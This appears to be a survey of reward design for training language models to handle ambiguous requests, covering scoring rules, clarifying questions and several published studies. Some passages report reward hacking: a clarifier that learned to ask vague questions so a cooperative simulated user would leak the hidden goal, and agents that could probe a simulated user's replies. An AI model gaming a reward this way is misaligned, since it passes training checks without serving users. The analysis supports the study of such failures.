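# One hidden intent or several valid readings in ambiguous training tasks for language models

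## What counts as a right answer when a request is ambiguous

Users leave things out of their requests to large language models. People do this to each other without much harm, since a listener can usually fill the gap from the situation. A model often has little information about the situation, so the request may be ambiguous, meaning it has more than one reading and each leads to its own answer or action.

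A model learns how to treat ambiguous requests partly through reinforcement learning. Developers have the model attempt a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. The result is a policy, the model's learned way of choosing what to do next, such as whether to ask or to answer. Most such tasks have a right answer for the grader to check against, but an ambiguous request has none until the task's designer decides what will count as one. Designers have done this in two ways. In hidden-intent tasks, they fix a single reading as what the user wants and hide it from the model, and only a response that fits this reading earns full reward. In several-readings tasks, they accept more than one reading as legitimate, and the reward takes all of them into account. The same response to the same request can score well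 in one kind of task and badly in the other.

### A question with two answers

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?", which could refer to the University of Louisville's men's or women's team. The question comes from a dataset that Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) built from real Google searches in *AmbigQA*. Crowd workers searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When they found several, they wrote a slightly edited version of the question for each answer, so that each version had only one answer. In the development and test sets, two workers did this separately for each question, and a third reviewed their work unless the two agreed exactly. In the larger training set, one worker handled each question and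 nobody reviewed the work.

The dataset has 14,042 questions, and more than half of those in the development and test portions have several answers. Some of the ambiguities are hard to see without research. For example, a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out has two answers, because it premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in ordinary cinemas on 16 November.

Which answers belong on such a list is a matter of judgement, and people disagree about it. When Min and colleagues scored one worker's answers against another's, the agreement was 60.8 out of 100. Berant and colleagues filtered the data before using it because some of the listed readings seemed implausible to them. AmbigQA also has no figures for how many people mean each reading.

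Berant and colleagues turn a question like this into a training task by running a short conversation. A program draws one of the listed readings, say the women's team, and gives it to a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person asking. The simulated user sends the model the original question without saying which team it means. If the model asks a clarifying question, the simulated user replies according to its reading. When the model gives its final response, the simulated user extracts the part that answers its question, and the grader compares this with the recorded answer. One such run, from the request to the scored response, is an episode. The reward is the accuracy of the answer minus a penalty for each clarifying question and each word of the final response.

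### Competing readings and missing facts

The Louisville question is ambiguous because different people mean different things by the same words, and each meaning already has a complete answer. The meaning of "Book a reasonable flight" is clear enough, but the model doesn't know the user's budget. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the source of the flight example, uses "semantic ambiguity" for requests with several valid interpretations, each with a potentially complete answer, and "underspecification" for requests that nobody can fulfil without the missing information.

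Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, make the same distinction and define underspecification formally. A task is underspecified if the states of affairs consistent with what the model knows don't all give the same answer. For example, if the model knows only that an animal can swim, the animal could be a penguin or a dolphin, so the task of identifying it is underspecified. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents, creates both kinds of task from one complete task, with one version that leaves a cue open to several interpretations and another that omits a key requirement.

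The practical difference for the reward is whether anyone can list the possibilities. A task-maker can list the answers to the Louisville question and credit all of them, and a model can list them for the user. A task about the flight will tend to have one hidden intent, which the model must ask about, infer or assume, because nobody can list every budget. The boundary is not sharp. Pu and colleagues classify "Send the report to the team" as missing context, but it could equally be read as a choice between two or three teams.

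A model facing either kind of gap can respond in a few ways. It can give a direct answer, committing to one reading without asking. It can ask the user a clarifying question. It can give a multi-answer, a single response with an answer for each reading. Or it can state an assumption before answering, as in "Taking this to be about the men's team," followed by the count.

Answers to different readings of a request cannot always be combined into one reply. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) give the example of a user who wants a database query for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and each reading needs a different query. Their model therefore labels each answer with its reading. They expect at most five pairs of readings and answers, and suggest that a clarifying question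 may be better when there are more.

### One question under four scoring rules

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the grader. Suppose that 70% of the people who type the Louisville question mean the men's team and 30% mean the women's. These shares are the prior over readings, or how likely each reading is before any clarifying question. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each clarifying question.

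With *one sampled hidden intent*, the grader stores the answer to a single reading, drawn afresh in each episode with the probabilities above. A model that always gives the men's count is right in seven episodes out of ten, so it earns 0.7 on average. A model that asks learns which team the user means, gives that count and earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The reward for a multi-answer depends on how the grader checks it. If the response must match the stored answer exactly, giving both counts earns 0. If the simulated user picks out the part it needs, the multi-answer earns 1 minus any length penalty, which beats asking as long as the penalty is under 0.1. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, looked for the stored answer anywhere in the response, because chat models tend to reply in full sentences. A list of both counts would pass that check with no penalty.

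When any valid reading is accepted, the grader stores both counts and gives 1 for either. A direct answer scores 1. Asking first leads to an answer that also scores 1, but a 0.1 penalty for the question reduces the total to 0.9, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to find out what the user meant. A response with multiple answers can score no higher than a direct answer.

Recall is the share of the valid answers that the response contains. With two valid readings, a response that gives one count scores 0.5 and a response that gives both scores 1. A model that asks a clarifying question and then gives the one count the user wanted scores 0.4, because asking deducts 0.1. This is the lowest of the three scores, even though the user got exactly the answer they wanted. Saparina and Lapata use recall as the reward on ambiguous requests. On unambiguous requests they use precision, the share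 of the response's answers that are valid, so an unnecessary second answer halves the reward. Without a penalty of this kind, a model could list more and more readings without lowering its score.

Two simulated users send the same question, each with a different reading in mind, and the reward is the share of them who get the answer they wanted. Giving the men's count satisfies one of the two and earns 0.5. If the model asks a clarifying question, each user can say which count they meant and both get it, so the model earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 after the deduction for asking. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) score responses in much the same way in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, but they deduct nothing for a question and break ties in favor of the direct answer.

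| Scoring rule | Direct answer (men's count) | Question, then one answer | Multi-answer | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled hidden intent, strict key | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | Question |
| One sampled hidden intent, user picks out its part | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 less length charge | Multi-answer if the length charge is below 0.1, otherwise question |
| Any valid reading accepted | 1 | 0.9 | 1 at most | Direct answer |
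| Recall over both readings | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | Multi-answer |
| Share of simulated users satisfied, strict key | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | Question |

There is no column for stated assumptions because none of these rules takes them into account. If the grader checks only the count, a model that names the men's team and gives the men's count gets the same reward as one that gives the count alone, even if naming the team helps the user.

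Graders can also mix the rules by giving partial credit for one valid answer and full credit for all of them. *A²Search* (2025) describes a question-answering model trained on data with several reference answers to a question. The reward is F1, which combines precision and recall. If two counts are correct, an answer that gives only one has full precision but half recall, so it earns an F1 of two thirds, while an answer that gives both earns 1.

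The direct answer scores 0.7 under the sampled-intent rule and 0.5 under the share-of-users rule only because the weights differ. If the two simulated users counted for 0.7 and 0.3, the averages would be identical. The weights made a large difference when Zhang and Choi tested GPT-3, a model from 2020, on AmbigQA. With readings sampled according to the answers that annotators had originally given, direct answers scored 51.8 and clarification added 10.0 points. With every reading weighted equally, direct answers scored 22.7 and clarification added 18.1 points. Equal weights make a clarifying question look more valuable than it would be to a typical user, but realistic weights let a model neglect people who meant a less common reading, so Zhang and Choi reported both.

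### When a question pays

For one sampled hidden intent the comparison between guessing and asking comes down to a short inequality. Let *p* be the probability of the likeliest reading and *c* the question cost. The best guess earns *p* on average, and asking earns 1 − *c*. Asking is better when 1 − *c* > *p*, or

*c* < 1 − *p*.

The model should ask when the penalty for asking is smaller than the probability that its best guess is wrong. In the example, the penalty is 0.1 and the probability is 0.3, so the model should ask. If 95% of people meant the men's team, the probability would fall to 0.05 and the model should answer without asking.

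In this small case, 1 − *p* is the value of information, a concept from decision theory that measures how much the model's best action improves, on average, once it has the reply. *Value of Information* (2026) gives a general method for a model that talks to a user. For each question it might ask, the model calculates the value of its best action after each possible reply, averages over the replies, and subtracts the value of acting now. It then asks the question whose gain exceeds the penalty for asking by the most, or acts if no gain exceeds the penalty.

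When a request is ambiguous, people seem to weigh, roughly, the risk of a wrong guess against the burden of a full answer. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) put 125 participants in situations like that of a bartender who is asked "What drinks do you have?" The bartender can name only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, list everything, or ask what the customer wants. In their model, a partial answer earns 1 or 0 depending on the customer's goal, and the full list always earns 1 minus a penalty for its length. Knowing the customer's goal is therefore worth the smaller of the risk of a wrong guess and the length penalty, so there is little to gain from asking when the penalty is small. With eight drinks on offer, participants asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted, while with four, the same uncertainty led them to list everything instead.

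A second experiment varied how serious a mistake would be, from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, and participants were more inclined to ask when the mistake was more serious. If a wrong answer loses *s* instead of 1, the inequality for when asking is better becomes *c* < *s*(1 − *p*).

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The example assumes that the user replies truthfully, that the model knows both counts, and that one question settles the matter.

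Suppose the reply points to the wrong team with probability *e*. A model that asks and believes the reply earns 1 − *e* − *c*, so asking is better than guessing only when *c* + *e* < 1 − *p*. With the numbers above, guessing is better once *e* exceeds 0.2. *CAPTURE* (2026), a work on personalised agents, also adds a fixed penalty for asking to the reply's error rate, and proves that a model can sometimes do better by weighing the reply against its other evidence. Simulated users do make such errors. In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) had a language model play the user, gave it the unambiguous version of a question, and checked its replies by hand. It clarified correctly about 99% of the time on two of their datasets, but 68% of the time on a third, where two things shared a name, because it sometimes supplied a detail that fitted both.

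Asking is also less useful when the model may not know the answer. If the model would get the women's count right only a quarter of the time, the gain from a question falls from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for asking. For this reason, Zhang and Choi separate uncertainty about what the user means from the model's lack of knowledge, since a clarifying question can resolve only the former. Even with clarification, GPT-3 reached only 61.8 in their more favourable setting.

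Two questions at 0.1 each would leave the model with 0.8, still ahead of the guess, but a third would erase that advantage. Huang and colleagues build problems that need up to four missing facts. To tell a penguin from a shark, a dolphin and a turtle, for example, a model may have to ask about gills, eggs and feathers. The models they tested tended to stop asking too soon. On logic problems with two facts missing, the models underestimated how many were missing about four times as often as they overestimated it.

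The inequality also needs a value for *p*, and nobody has a good one. Zhang and Choi consider the true distribution of what people mean intractable to collect, partly because it shifts with time and place. Berant and colleagues treat all listed readings as equally likely. For Louisville, that would set *p* at 0.5 and make a question look worthwhile whenever the penalty for asking is below 0.5, compared with 0.3 under the invented prior.

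### Noticing without asking

Kuhn and colleagues found in 2022 that language models of the time could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones but almost never asked for clarification. They made 200 trivia questions ambiguous, for example by changing "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" to "Where in England was she born?" After a few labelled examples, a version of GPT-3 reliably sorted the ambiguous questions from the clear ones, but by default it answered without asking. Having the model check for ambiguity first, and ask only when it found some, raised its score from about 34 to 54 out of 100, on a measure that multiplied the credit by 0.8 whenever the model asked about a clear question.

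For some time, language models could recognise many ambiguous questions but rarely asked for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found this pattern again on AmbigQA in ten models, the newest of them GPT-4.1. When told to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models labelled 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones correctly, but even the model that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5%. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so the 60 to 80% overstates how well they recognised ambiguity.

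Zhang and colleagues suspect that models notice ambiguity but don't ask about it because of how developers collect human preferences. Annotators usually rank candidate replies one turn at a time, without seeing what a clarifying question would lead to, and a complete answer that assumes too much looks better to them than an incomplete exchange. In the terms of the example, these annotators come close to accepting any valid reading, and under that rule a clarifying question can only rank below a valid answer.

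Later models differ widely in how often they ask for clarification. Pu and colleagues gave several of them tasks with details removed and a tool for asking the user questions as they worked. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 97% of its trials on one set of tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never used it on a set of programming tasks. Models still seem prone to answer without asking when the task is programming. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), nearly all the models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked fewer questions than the ambiguous requirements called for, and extra reasoning before the answer did not make them ask more.

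## Details removed from a complete specification

To train a model to ask about missing details, a task-maker has to know what is missing, but real requests rarely come with a record of what the user left out. The task-maker can instead start with a complete request, remove some of its details and keep a list of them. In the resulting hidden-intent task, the hidden intent is a set of details rather than one item from a list, so a model can earn part of the reward by recovering some of them.

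In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) use this method to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, to ask questions before an image generator draws a picture.

### From a full description to a short request

The complete specifications come from DOCCI, a dataset of photographs with long, human-written descriptions. A second language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, splits each description into atomic details, each stating one fact. It also writes a yes-or-no check for each detail, such as "Is the caution sign weathered?", and gives the detail a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it matters to the picture. Pranav M R and colleagues kept the 479 of 2,000 descriptions that had at least 20 details, and split them into 290 for training, 111 for validation and 78 for testing.

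A program then picks a number *k* between 1 and 15 and removes *k* details at random, with more heavily weighted details more likely to be removed. Gemini rewrites the rest as a request of one to three sentences, with instructions to keep every remaining detail and not hint at the removed ones. In one test case, the request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole in the corner. It keeps 14 details and omits 8, including the blue sky, the black horse and buggy on the sign, and the direction they face.

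Real users probably leave out different things. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that people often omit what seems obvious to them, whereas this procedure tends to remove what matters most. For example, few people who wanted a picture of that sign would forget to mention the horse and buggy.

In each episode, Qwen3-8B receives only the short request and asks one question at a time. The simulated user, also Gemini, has the full description and instructions to answer only the question asked. During training, the model asks exactly *k* questions, one for each hidden detail, though it isn't told *k*. It then writes a description of 100 to 180 words for the image generator, filling any remaining gaps with the most likely choice. The grader evaluates only this description, so training requires no images.

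### Scoring the recovered details

The reward is the share of the hidden details that the final description contains, which Pranav M R and colleagues call the recovered utility:

*u* = Σ *wᵢ* *χᵢ*(*y*) / Σ *wᵢ*

Both sums run over the hidden details. Here *y* is the final description, *wᵢ* is the weight of detail *i*, and *χᵢ*(*y*) is 1 if the description states or clearly implies that detail and 0 otherwise. In training every weight is 1, so the reward is the number of recovered details divided by *k*. A model that recovers only three of the eight details (the horse and buggy, their direction, and the blue sky) earns 3/8 = 0.375. With Gemini's weights it would earn 2.3/5.4, about 0.43. The choice of weights made little difference in practice, since both versions ranked the models in the same order.

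If *a* is the share of the total weight already in the request, and the model preserves what the request says, the user's overall satisfaction is *a* + (1 − *a*)*u*. The satisfaction the model could achieve from the request alone doesn't depend on its questions. A model that maximises *u* at the end of the conversation therefore also maximises the combined value of the information it gets from its questions, provided that it uses the answers well.

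A model can earn some of the reward without asking questions. For example, a model that puts a blue sky in every outdoor daytime scene will recover that detail by guessing. The training method deals with this using a step from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The model attempts each task 32 times, and the program subtracts the average reward of the 32 attempts from each attempt's reward. Training makes the behaviour in an attempt more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative.

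Suppose every attempt at the caution-sign task guesses the blue sky, and the group's average reward is 4/8. An attempt that recovers four more details through questions earns 5/8, which is 1/8 above average, and one that recovers only two more earns 3/8, which is 1/8 below. If the sky didn't count, every reward and the average would fall by 1/8 and the differences would stay the same, so the guess earns no credit.

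This works completely only when every attempt makes the same guess. If half the attempts mention a blue sky, they gain an advantage over the rest that is unrelated to their questions. Pranav M R and colleagues treat this advantage as noise that averages out. It could also teach the model to guess better, because training adjusts the words of the final description as well as the questions. The results without questions suggest that this happened little, if at all.

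### Better questions and unchanged guesses

With a patient simulated user, who answers all *k* questions, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details on the test tasks, and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When Pranav M R and colleagues had the models write the description without asking anything, recovery was 14.8% before training and 13.6% after. Asking questions therefore raised recovery by about 13 percentage points before training and about 65 after.

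They also trained a version with an impatient user, who stops answering at a random point, after about two thirds of the questions on average. The version trained with the patient user did slightly better even when tested with an impatient user, recovering 69.1% against 65.9%, although training with the impatient user might have taught the model to ask its most valuable questions first.

In another test, the model could ask up to 2*k* questions and decided before each one whether to ask it. Both trained versions stopped too early. With a patient user, the patient-trained version asked about 1.9 fewer questions than in the fixed setting, and the impatient-trained version asked about 4.8 fewer. The tasks hid between eight and nine details on average. Across all comparisons, recovery was 7 to 13 points lower than with a fixed number of questions.

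With the number of questions fixed, each question from the trained models was also 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's, and each reply was 7 to 10 words longer. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a longer exchange. When the models chose when to stop, training raised recovery by 45 to 58 points, but only by 6 to 17 points after adjusting for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and final descriptions. That adjustment probably also removes some of the real benefit, since a good question tends to get a fuller answer.

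### Real people with a photograph to match

A preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions tested whether the improvement carried over to real users. In each session, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image that would match it, and answered the model's questions until they chose to stop or had answered 15. Each person did three sessions with the trained model and three with the untrained one.

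With the trained model, participants answered fewer questions, an average of 2.81 against 4.90 with the untrained model, and got closer matches. The researchers measured similarity using a model that turns texts and images into vectors, which a program can compare. Between the participant's request and the final description, similarity to the reference description rose by 0.035 with the trained model and 0.018 with the untrained one. For the generated images, similarity to the photograph rose by 0.016 and 0.009, respectively. Sessions with the trained model were also shorter, at 440 seconds against 534, although the conversations contained more words. Training made no significant difference for people who answered one question or none, as one would expect if the benefit came from the questions.

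The participants could see the photograph, so they could answer almost any question about it. Someone who wants a picture but hasn't settled on the details would find such questions harder. The study also didn't test whether the model could judge when to stop asking, because it continued until the participant ended the conversation.

### No reward for leaving a question out

Every training episode hides at least one detail, so the model never sees a request that is already specific enough. It must always ask exactly *k* questions, so it never chooses between asking and answering. The asking threshold has no effect, because questions are mandatory and carry no penalty. Since the reward only compares one set of *k* questions with another, the model learns what to ask but doesn't practice recognizing when no question is needed.

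When the trained model chooses whether to ask, it uses a separate prompt that was not part of its training. With this prompt, the untrained model rarely asked, while the trained versions asked in most episodes but stopped asking too soon. Practice in asking therefore seems to have made the models more likely to ask, but training did not make their decisions about when to ask accurate. Nobody knows how the trained model would treat a complete request, because all 78 test tasks also have details missing.

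Adding complete requests to the training set wouldn't fix this by itself. When a request has no hidden details, both sums in the formula are zero and the reward is undefined. The designers could reward the user's overall satisfaction instead, but for a complete request, satisfaction would be 1 whether or not the model asked anything. The model would have a reason to answer directly only if the reward also penalized each question.

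Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train on both clear and ambiguous questions and directly reward the decision to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 for failing to do so or for asking about a clear one. On a dataset of questions about financial tables, their larger model asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. The penalty made the model selective, but only 16% of the questions in that dataset are ambiguous. If the test questions have the same mix, about six in ten of the conversations in which the model asked for clarification were about clear questions. The method also requires every training question to be labeled as ambiguous or clear.

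A test made by removing details from complete requests can also include the originals. This matters because a model that always asks would get a perfect score on the vague requests alone. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, took 250 complete queries from users of a commercial assistant and made two vaguer versions of each. A model should ask about the vague versions and answer the complete ones. Their trained model drew out missing information on more than 88% of the vague queries without asking too often about the complete ones. *CLEAT* (2026), another method for training agents to ask, reached an asking rate of 85.6% on vague instructions and made the right decision on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and complete. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in how often they made the right decision.

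A missing detail doesn't always call for a question either. In LHAW, the set of agent tasks described earlier, Pu and colleagues remove details from office, programming and tool-use tasks and run agents on each altered task several times without a user to ask. A detail counts as critical if the agents always fail without it. If they reliably succeed, they can infer the detail, and the task counts as "benign". On the 20 benign tasks in the tool-use set, GPT-5.2 solved 19 without a user and 17 when it could ask one. A difference of two tasks is too small to show that asking did harm, but there was clearly little to gain from it. Pu and colleagues also told the agents that the task might be missing critical information, which probably encouraged them to ask.

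### Questions that the specification doesn't answer

A model can ask about something the description doesn't cover, however long the description is. The simulated user in the image study then replies that it has no preference. Pranav M R and colleagues audited 667 replies to the patient-trained model and found that 15% were no-preference replies.

Such a reply usually wastes a question, and with *k* questions for *k* details, that leaves the model one fewer chance to recover something that counts. Training therefore steers the model towards the topics that DOCCI's annotators tended to describe, which may not be those that matter most to a user. In an example from the paper, a user asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table matters more than the food. But the DOCCI descriptions cover what is visible in a photograph, so a question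 about the picture's purpose would probably get "no preference", even though a real user's answer could settle several details at once.

In LHAW, the simulated user instead answers only questions about the removed details and tells the agent to use its best judgment on anything else. "No preference" means that any choice will do, which fits the image study's grader, since it checks only the hidden details. "Use your best judgment" leaves the decision to the agent, but some choices may still be wrong and can make it fail the task. For the tool-use tasks, Pu and colleagues changed the instructions so that the user says it isn't sure or can't remember. That reply suggests that a right answer may exist and that the agent should look for it with its own tools.

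The "best judgment" reply also reveals that the task-maker didn't remove the detail in question, which a real user wouldn't know. If asking questions carried no penalty, an agent could ask about one topic after another until it got a different kind of reply. Pu and colleagues only test models, so their agents couldn't learn this strategy from a reward, but a model trained with the same simulated user might.

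Other designers use the reward to discourage fruitless questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains a software engineering model to prefer questions that are relevant to the task and that the user can answer. The 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. If a question recovers no missing information, Zhang, Bao and colleagues score it below the average expected outcome of the questions available at that point in the conversation, because it has used up a turn.

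### Vague questions that exploit a helpful user

If the simulated user reveals too much, a model can recover the hidden details without working out what is missing. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, encountered this problem with an agent that handles retail and airline customer service. Each time the agent uses a software tool, a separate small model called the clarifier reads the conversation and decides whether to ask the customer a question. The customer is a simulated user with a hidden goal.

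The clarifier's reward measures how much the exchange helps a language model predict the customer's goal:

*R* = [log *P*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log *P*(*G* | *x*)] / *L*

Here *G* is the written goal, *L* is its length in tokens, *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* is the question and *A* is the reply. The reward is zero if the clarifier doesn't ask, which allows a comparison between asking and not asking that the image study lacks. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers. Asking them to confirm a choice they had already made earned a reward of −0.05, while asking how they wanted to pay earned 0.65, because the reply contained a gift card number that was part of the goal.

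In preliminary experiments, the clarifier trained with a cooperative user instructed to reveal information gradually. This user answered questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of the goal. The clarifier soon learned to ask such vague questions repeatedly. This earned high rewards in training but failed on harder tasks that required specific questions.

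Deng and colleagues then wrote a stricter prompt for the simulated user, telling it to answer vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked," or to ask the clarifier to be more specific. They used the strict user only for training and kept the cooperative one for testing. Training reduced the clarifier's questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task and raised the agent's success rate from 14.9% to 17.8%. The agent succeeded 18% of the time when the customer explained everything at the start, so better questions could have raised the rate only slightly further. The main results don't include a clarifier trained with the cooperative user, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the stricter prompt.

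The strict user's reply, "No, that's all," is false whenever part of the goal is still hidden. Training on such replies gives a model little reason to rely on the same answer from a real customer who means it. In the image study, the simulated user answers open-ended questions with "Ask me about one specific thing," which blocks the same trick without a false statement.

Even so, the trained model in the image study may have found a milder version of the trick. In their audit, Pranav M R and colleagues found that the simulated user revealed 81% of the hidden details to the patient-trained model in response to questions that named a topic but not the particular property. The simulated user's instructions allow one detail per reply, but 31% of its replies gave two or more. With human participants, the trained model asked questions such as "What elements should be included in the scene", while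 the untrained model asked "What color are the lanterns?" Pranav M R and colleagues conclude that the trained model doesn't simply exploit the simulated user, because only 1% of the details were about something the model hadn't asked about. The study with real people supports this conclusion, since participants gave long answers to the broad questions and got closer matches after answering fewer questions.

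## One target among several candidates

A request like "What size is that jacket?" can refer to any of several jackets, so a task-maker who wants a single right answer has to decide which one the user means. That jacket is the target, and an answer about it earns full reward. The task-maker can take the target from what a real user went on to say, draw it at random, or choose one that a model is unlikely to guess. The method affects the model's incentive to ask a question rather than trust its first guess.

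### A reference game in a shop

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) turns SIMMC 2.1, a collection of shopping dialogues, into a game. Each episode starts when a customer refers to an item in a pictured shop. The model receives the conversation so far and a list of candidates with their brands, prices, sizes, review scores and positions, but not their colours or patterns. It can name a candidate, which ends the episode, or ask about one property. If it asks, a scripted user replies with the target's true value for that property.

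A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1. The model can ask up to three questions, each of which lowers its score by 0.1. With two equally likely candidates, a guess scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 on average. If the model first asks a question that separates the two, it answers correctly and scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. With four equally likely candidates, a guess averages −0.5, while a model that needs all three questions to find the right one still scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

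Because a wrong answer scores −1 instead of 0, guessing is better than asking one question only when the most likely candidate has a probability above 0.95, compared with 0.9 in the Louisville example.

About two thirds of the training episodes list only one candidate, so the model should answer at once. For the others, Khebour and Krishnaswamy use an oracle, a program that knows the target and keeps asking about the property that best splits the remaining candidates. They use the number of questions the oracle needs as the standard for when a model should stop asking.

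### Where the target comes from

SIMMC 2.1 lists the items that an ambiguous remark could refer to, but it doesn't always show which one the customer meant. Khebour and Krishnaswamy therefore search the rest of the dialogue for the first turn that narrows the list. In 48% of the ambiguous training episodes, this turn is about a single item, which becomes the target. In 29%, it is about two items, and they take the first. In the remaining 23%, no later turn narrows the list, and they pick a candidate at random.

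Choosing a target at random gives the scripted user a preference that the real customer never showed. The customer may have had one item in mind and not mentioned it again, or may have been happy with any of them. A shopper who didn't mind would answer "Is it on the left or the right?" with "Either". The scripted user always describes the target instead, so the model learns that such questions have a definite answer worth finding. The simulated user in the image study could at least reply that it had no preference.

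Taking the first of two items creates a different problem, because the customer may have wanted both. The game can count only one item as correct, even when the customer asks about two. In one episode, for example, a customer asks for the sizes of both a gray jacket and a red and white one.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that these choices change which object is correct but not which questions are useful, since the same properties separate the candidates whichever one is the target. Consistent with this, their method, BACE, named the target in 97.6% of the ambiguous test episodes where a later turn settled it and in 97.1% of the others. But a model can score this well whether or not the customer had a preference, so the score doesn't show that the questions helped anyone. Khebour and Krishnaswamy acknowledge that the target may not be the object the user meant.

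Random targets also give the model no reason to judge which candidate is likely. In a real conversation, an item the assistant has just recommended is probably a better guess than one at the far end of the shop. Such clues don't help predict a randomly drawn target, so on those episodes the model does best by treating all candidates as equally likely.

### Learning when to stop

Khebour and Krishnaswamy use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024. Before training, when they told it only that it was a shopping assistant and should respond to the user, it asked a question in 51.9% of the test episodes that needed none and answered 73.9% of the ambiguous requests without asking. Its average reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 when they told it to always answer immediately. On a separate development set, most of the first replies that counted as questions (234 of 368) were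 offers or follow-ups, such as asking whether the customer needed anything else. Only six asked which item the customer meant.

Training the model to imitate the oracle raised its reward to 0.938. Khebour and Krishnaswamy then tried to improve the imitation model with three reinforcement learning methods:

- GRPO, which the image study also used, gives every question in an attempt the same credit, so it reinforces a useful question and a redundant one equally if they occur together.
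- ArCHer adds a critic, a second set of trained weights that estimates the reward each question or answer will lead to, and uses these estimates to train the model that writes them.
- BACE leaves the imitation model unchanged and trains only a chooser. At each turn, the imitation model writes one possible question and one possible answer, and the chooser picks whichever it expects to earn more. A program tracks which candidates still fit the user's replies and tells the chooser how many remain.

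The table gives each method's average reward on the 2,483 test episodes, and how often it asked exactly as many questions as the oracle.

| Method | Average reward | Right number, one needed | Right number, two needed | Right number, three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.486 | 15.5% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Imitation of the oracle | 0.938 | 97.8% | 89.1% | 66.7% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 99.2% | 70.2% | 35.0% |
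| ArCHer | 0.918 | 98.5% | 64.7% | 34.2% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 97.8% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

The trained models earn similar rewards because most of the test is easy. The list of candidates has one item when the request is clear and several when it is ambiguous, so the model can use its length to decide whether to ask a question. All the trained models made this decision almost perfectly. They differed mainly on the 232 episodes that needed at least two questions, where GRPO and ArCHer often answered while two or more candidates were still possible. An assistant in a real shop would also have to work out the list itself, which would make it harder to decide whether to ask.

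BACE beats imitation by only 0.002, but it can learn from the outcome of each episode, whereas the oracle must know the target. BACE still depends on the imitation model to write its questions. When Khebour and Krishnaswamy gave BACE a weaker imitation model, which scored 0.908 by itself, BACE reached 0.945 with a shorter training run.

### Ask while more than one candidate remains

In every training run, over 99% of BACE's decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one candidate remains. To find out what the chooser relied on, Khebour and Krishnaswamy gave it figures computed as if the replies had ruled nothing out. This changed 220 of its 690 decisions. In 218 of these, only one candidate was actually left, but the chooser asked again.

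The rule suits the game because, when candidates are equally likely, a guess between two of them has a 50% chance of being right, far below the 95% threshold. Another question that can separate them is therefore always worth 0.1. A program that counted the candidates could follow the same rule without any training.

The rule works less well if the user wants information and doesn't care which object it comes from. Suppose a customer asks "What size is that jacket?" and both jackets they could mean are a medium. In the game, naming either jacket at once earns 0 on average, while asking whether it is on the left or the right earns 0.9, so the model should ask. If the grader checked the size instead, an immediate answer would earn 1 and asking first would earn 0.9. Asking would help only if a later step depended on which jacket the customer meant, such as putting it in the cart.

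In a similar case from the game's own data, a customer asks for an item's rating, and seven items could be the target. After the model asks about available sizes, two remain, both rated 2.9. The model could now give the rating, but the game requires it to ask another question to identify the target.

The request about the gray jacket and the red and white one shows how this affects the scores. It had eight candidates, and five were the same jacket, available in XS and L. Asking about the brand left only those five, so the target's sizes were already known. BACE asked two more questions, named the target and earned 0.7. The GRPO and ArCHer models asked one more question and named a different copy of the jacket. They received −1.2, although that copy came in the same sizes.

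### Targets chosen because they are unlikely

A target picked at random is sometimes the candidate a model would have guessed. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose targets that models would usually miss in *InteractComp*. Their benchmark, first released in October 2025, has 210 questions in English and Chinese for search agents, which are models that search the web before answering.

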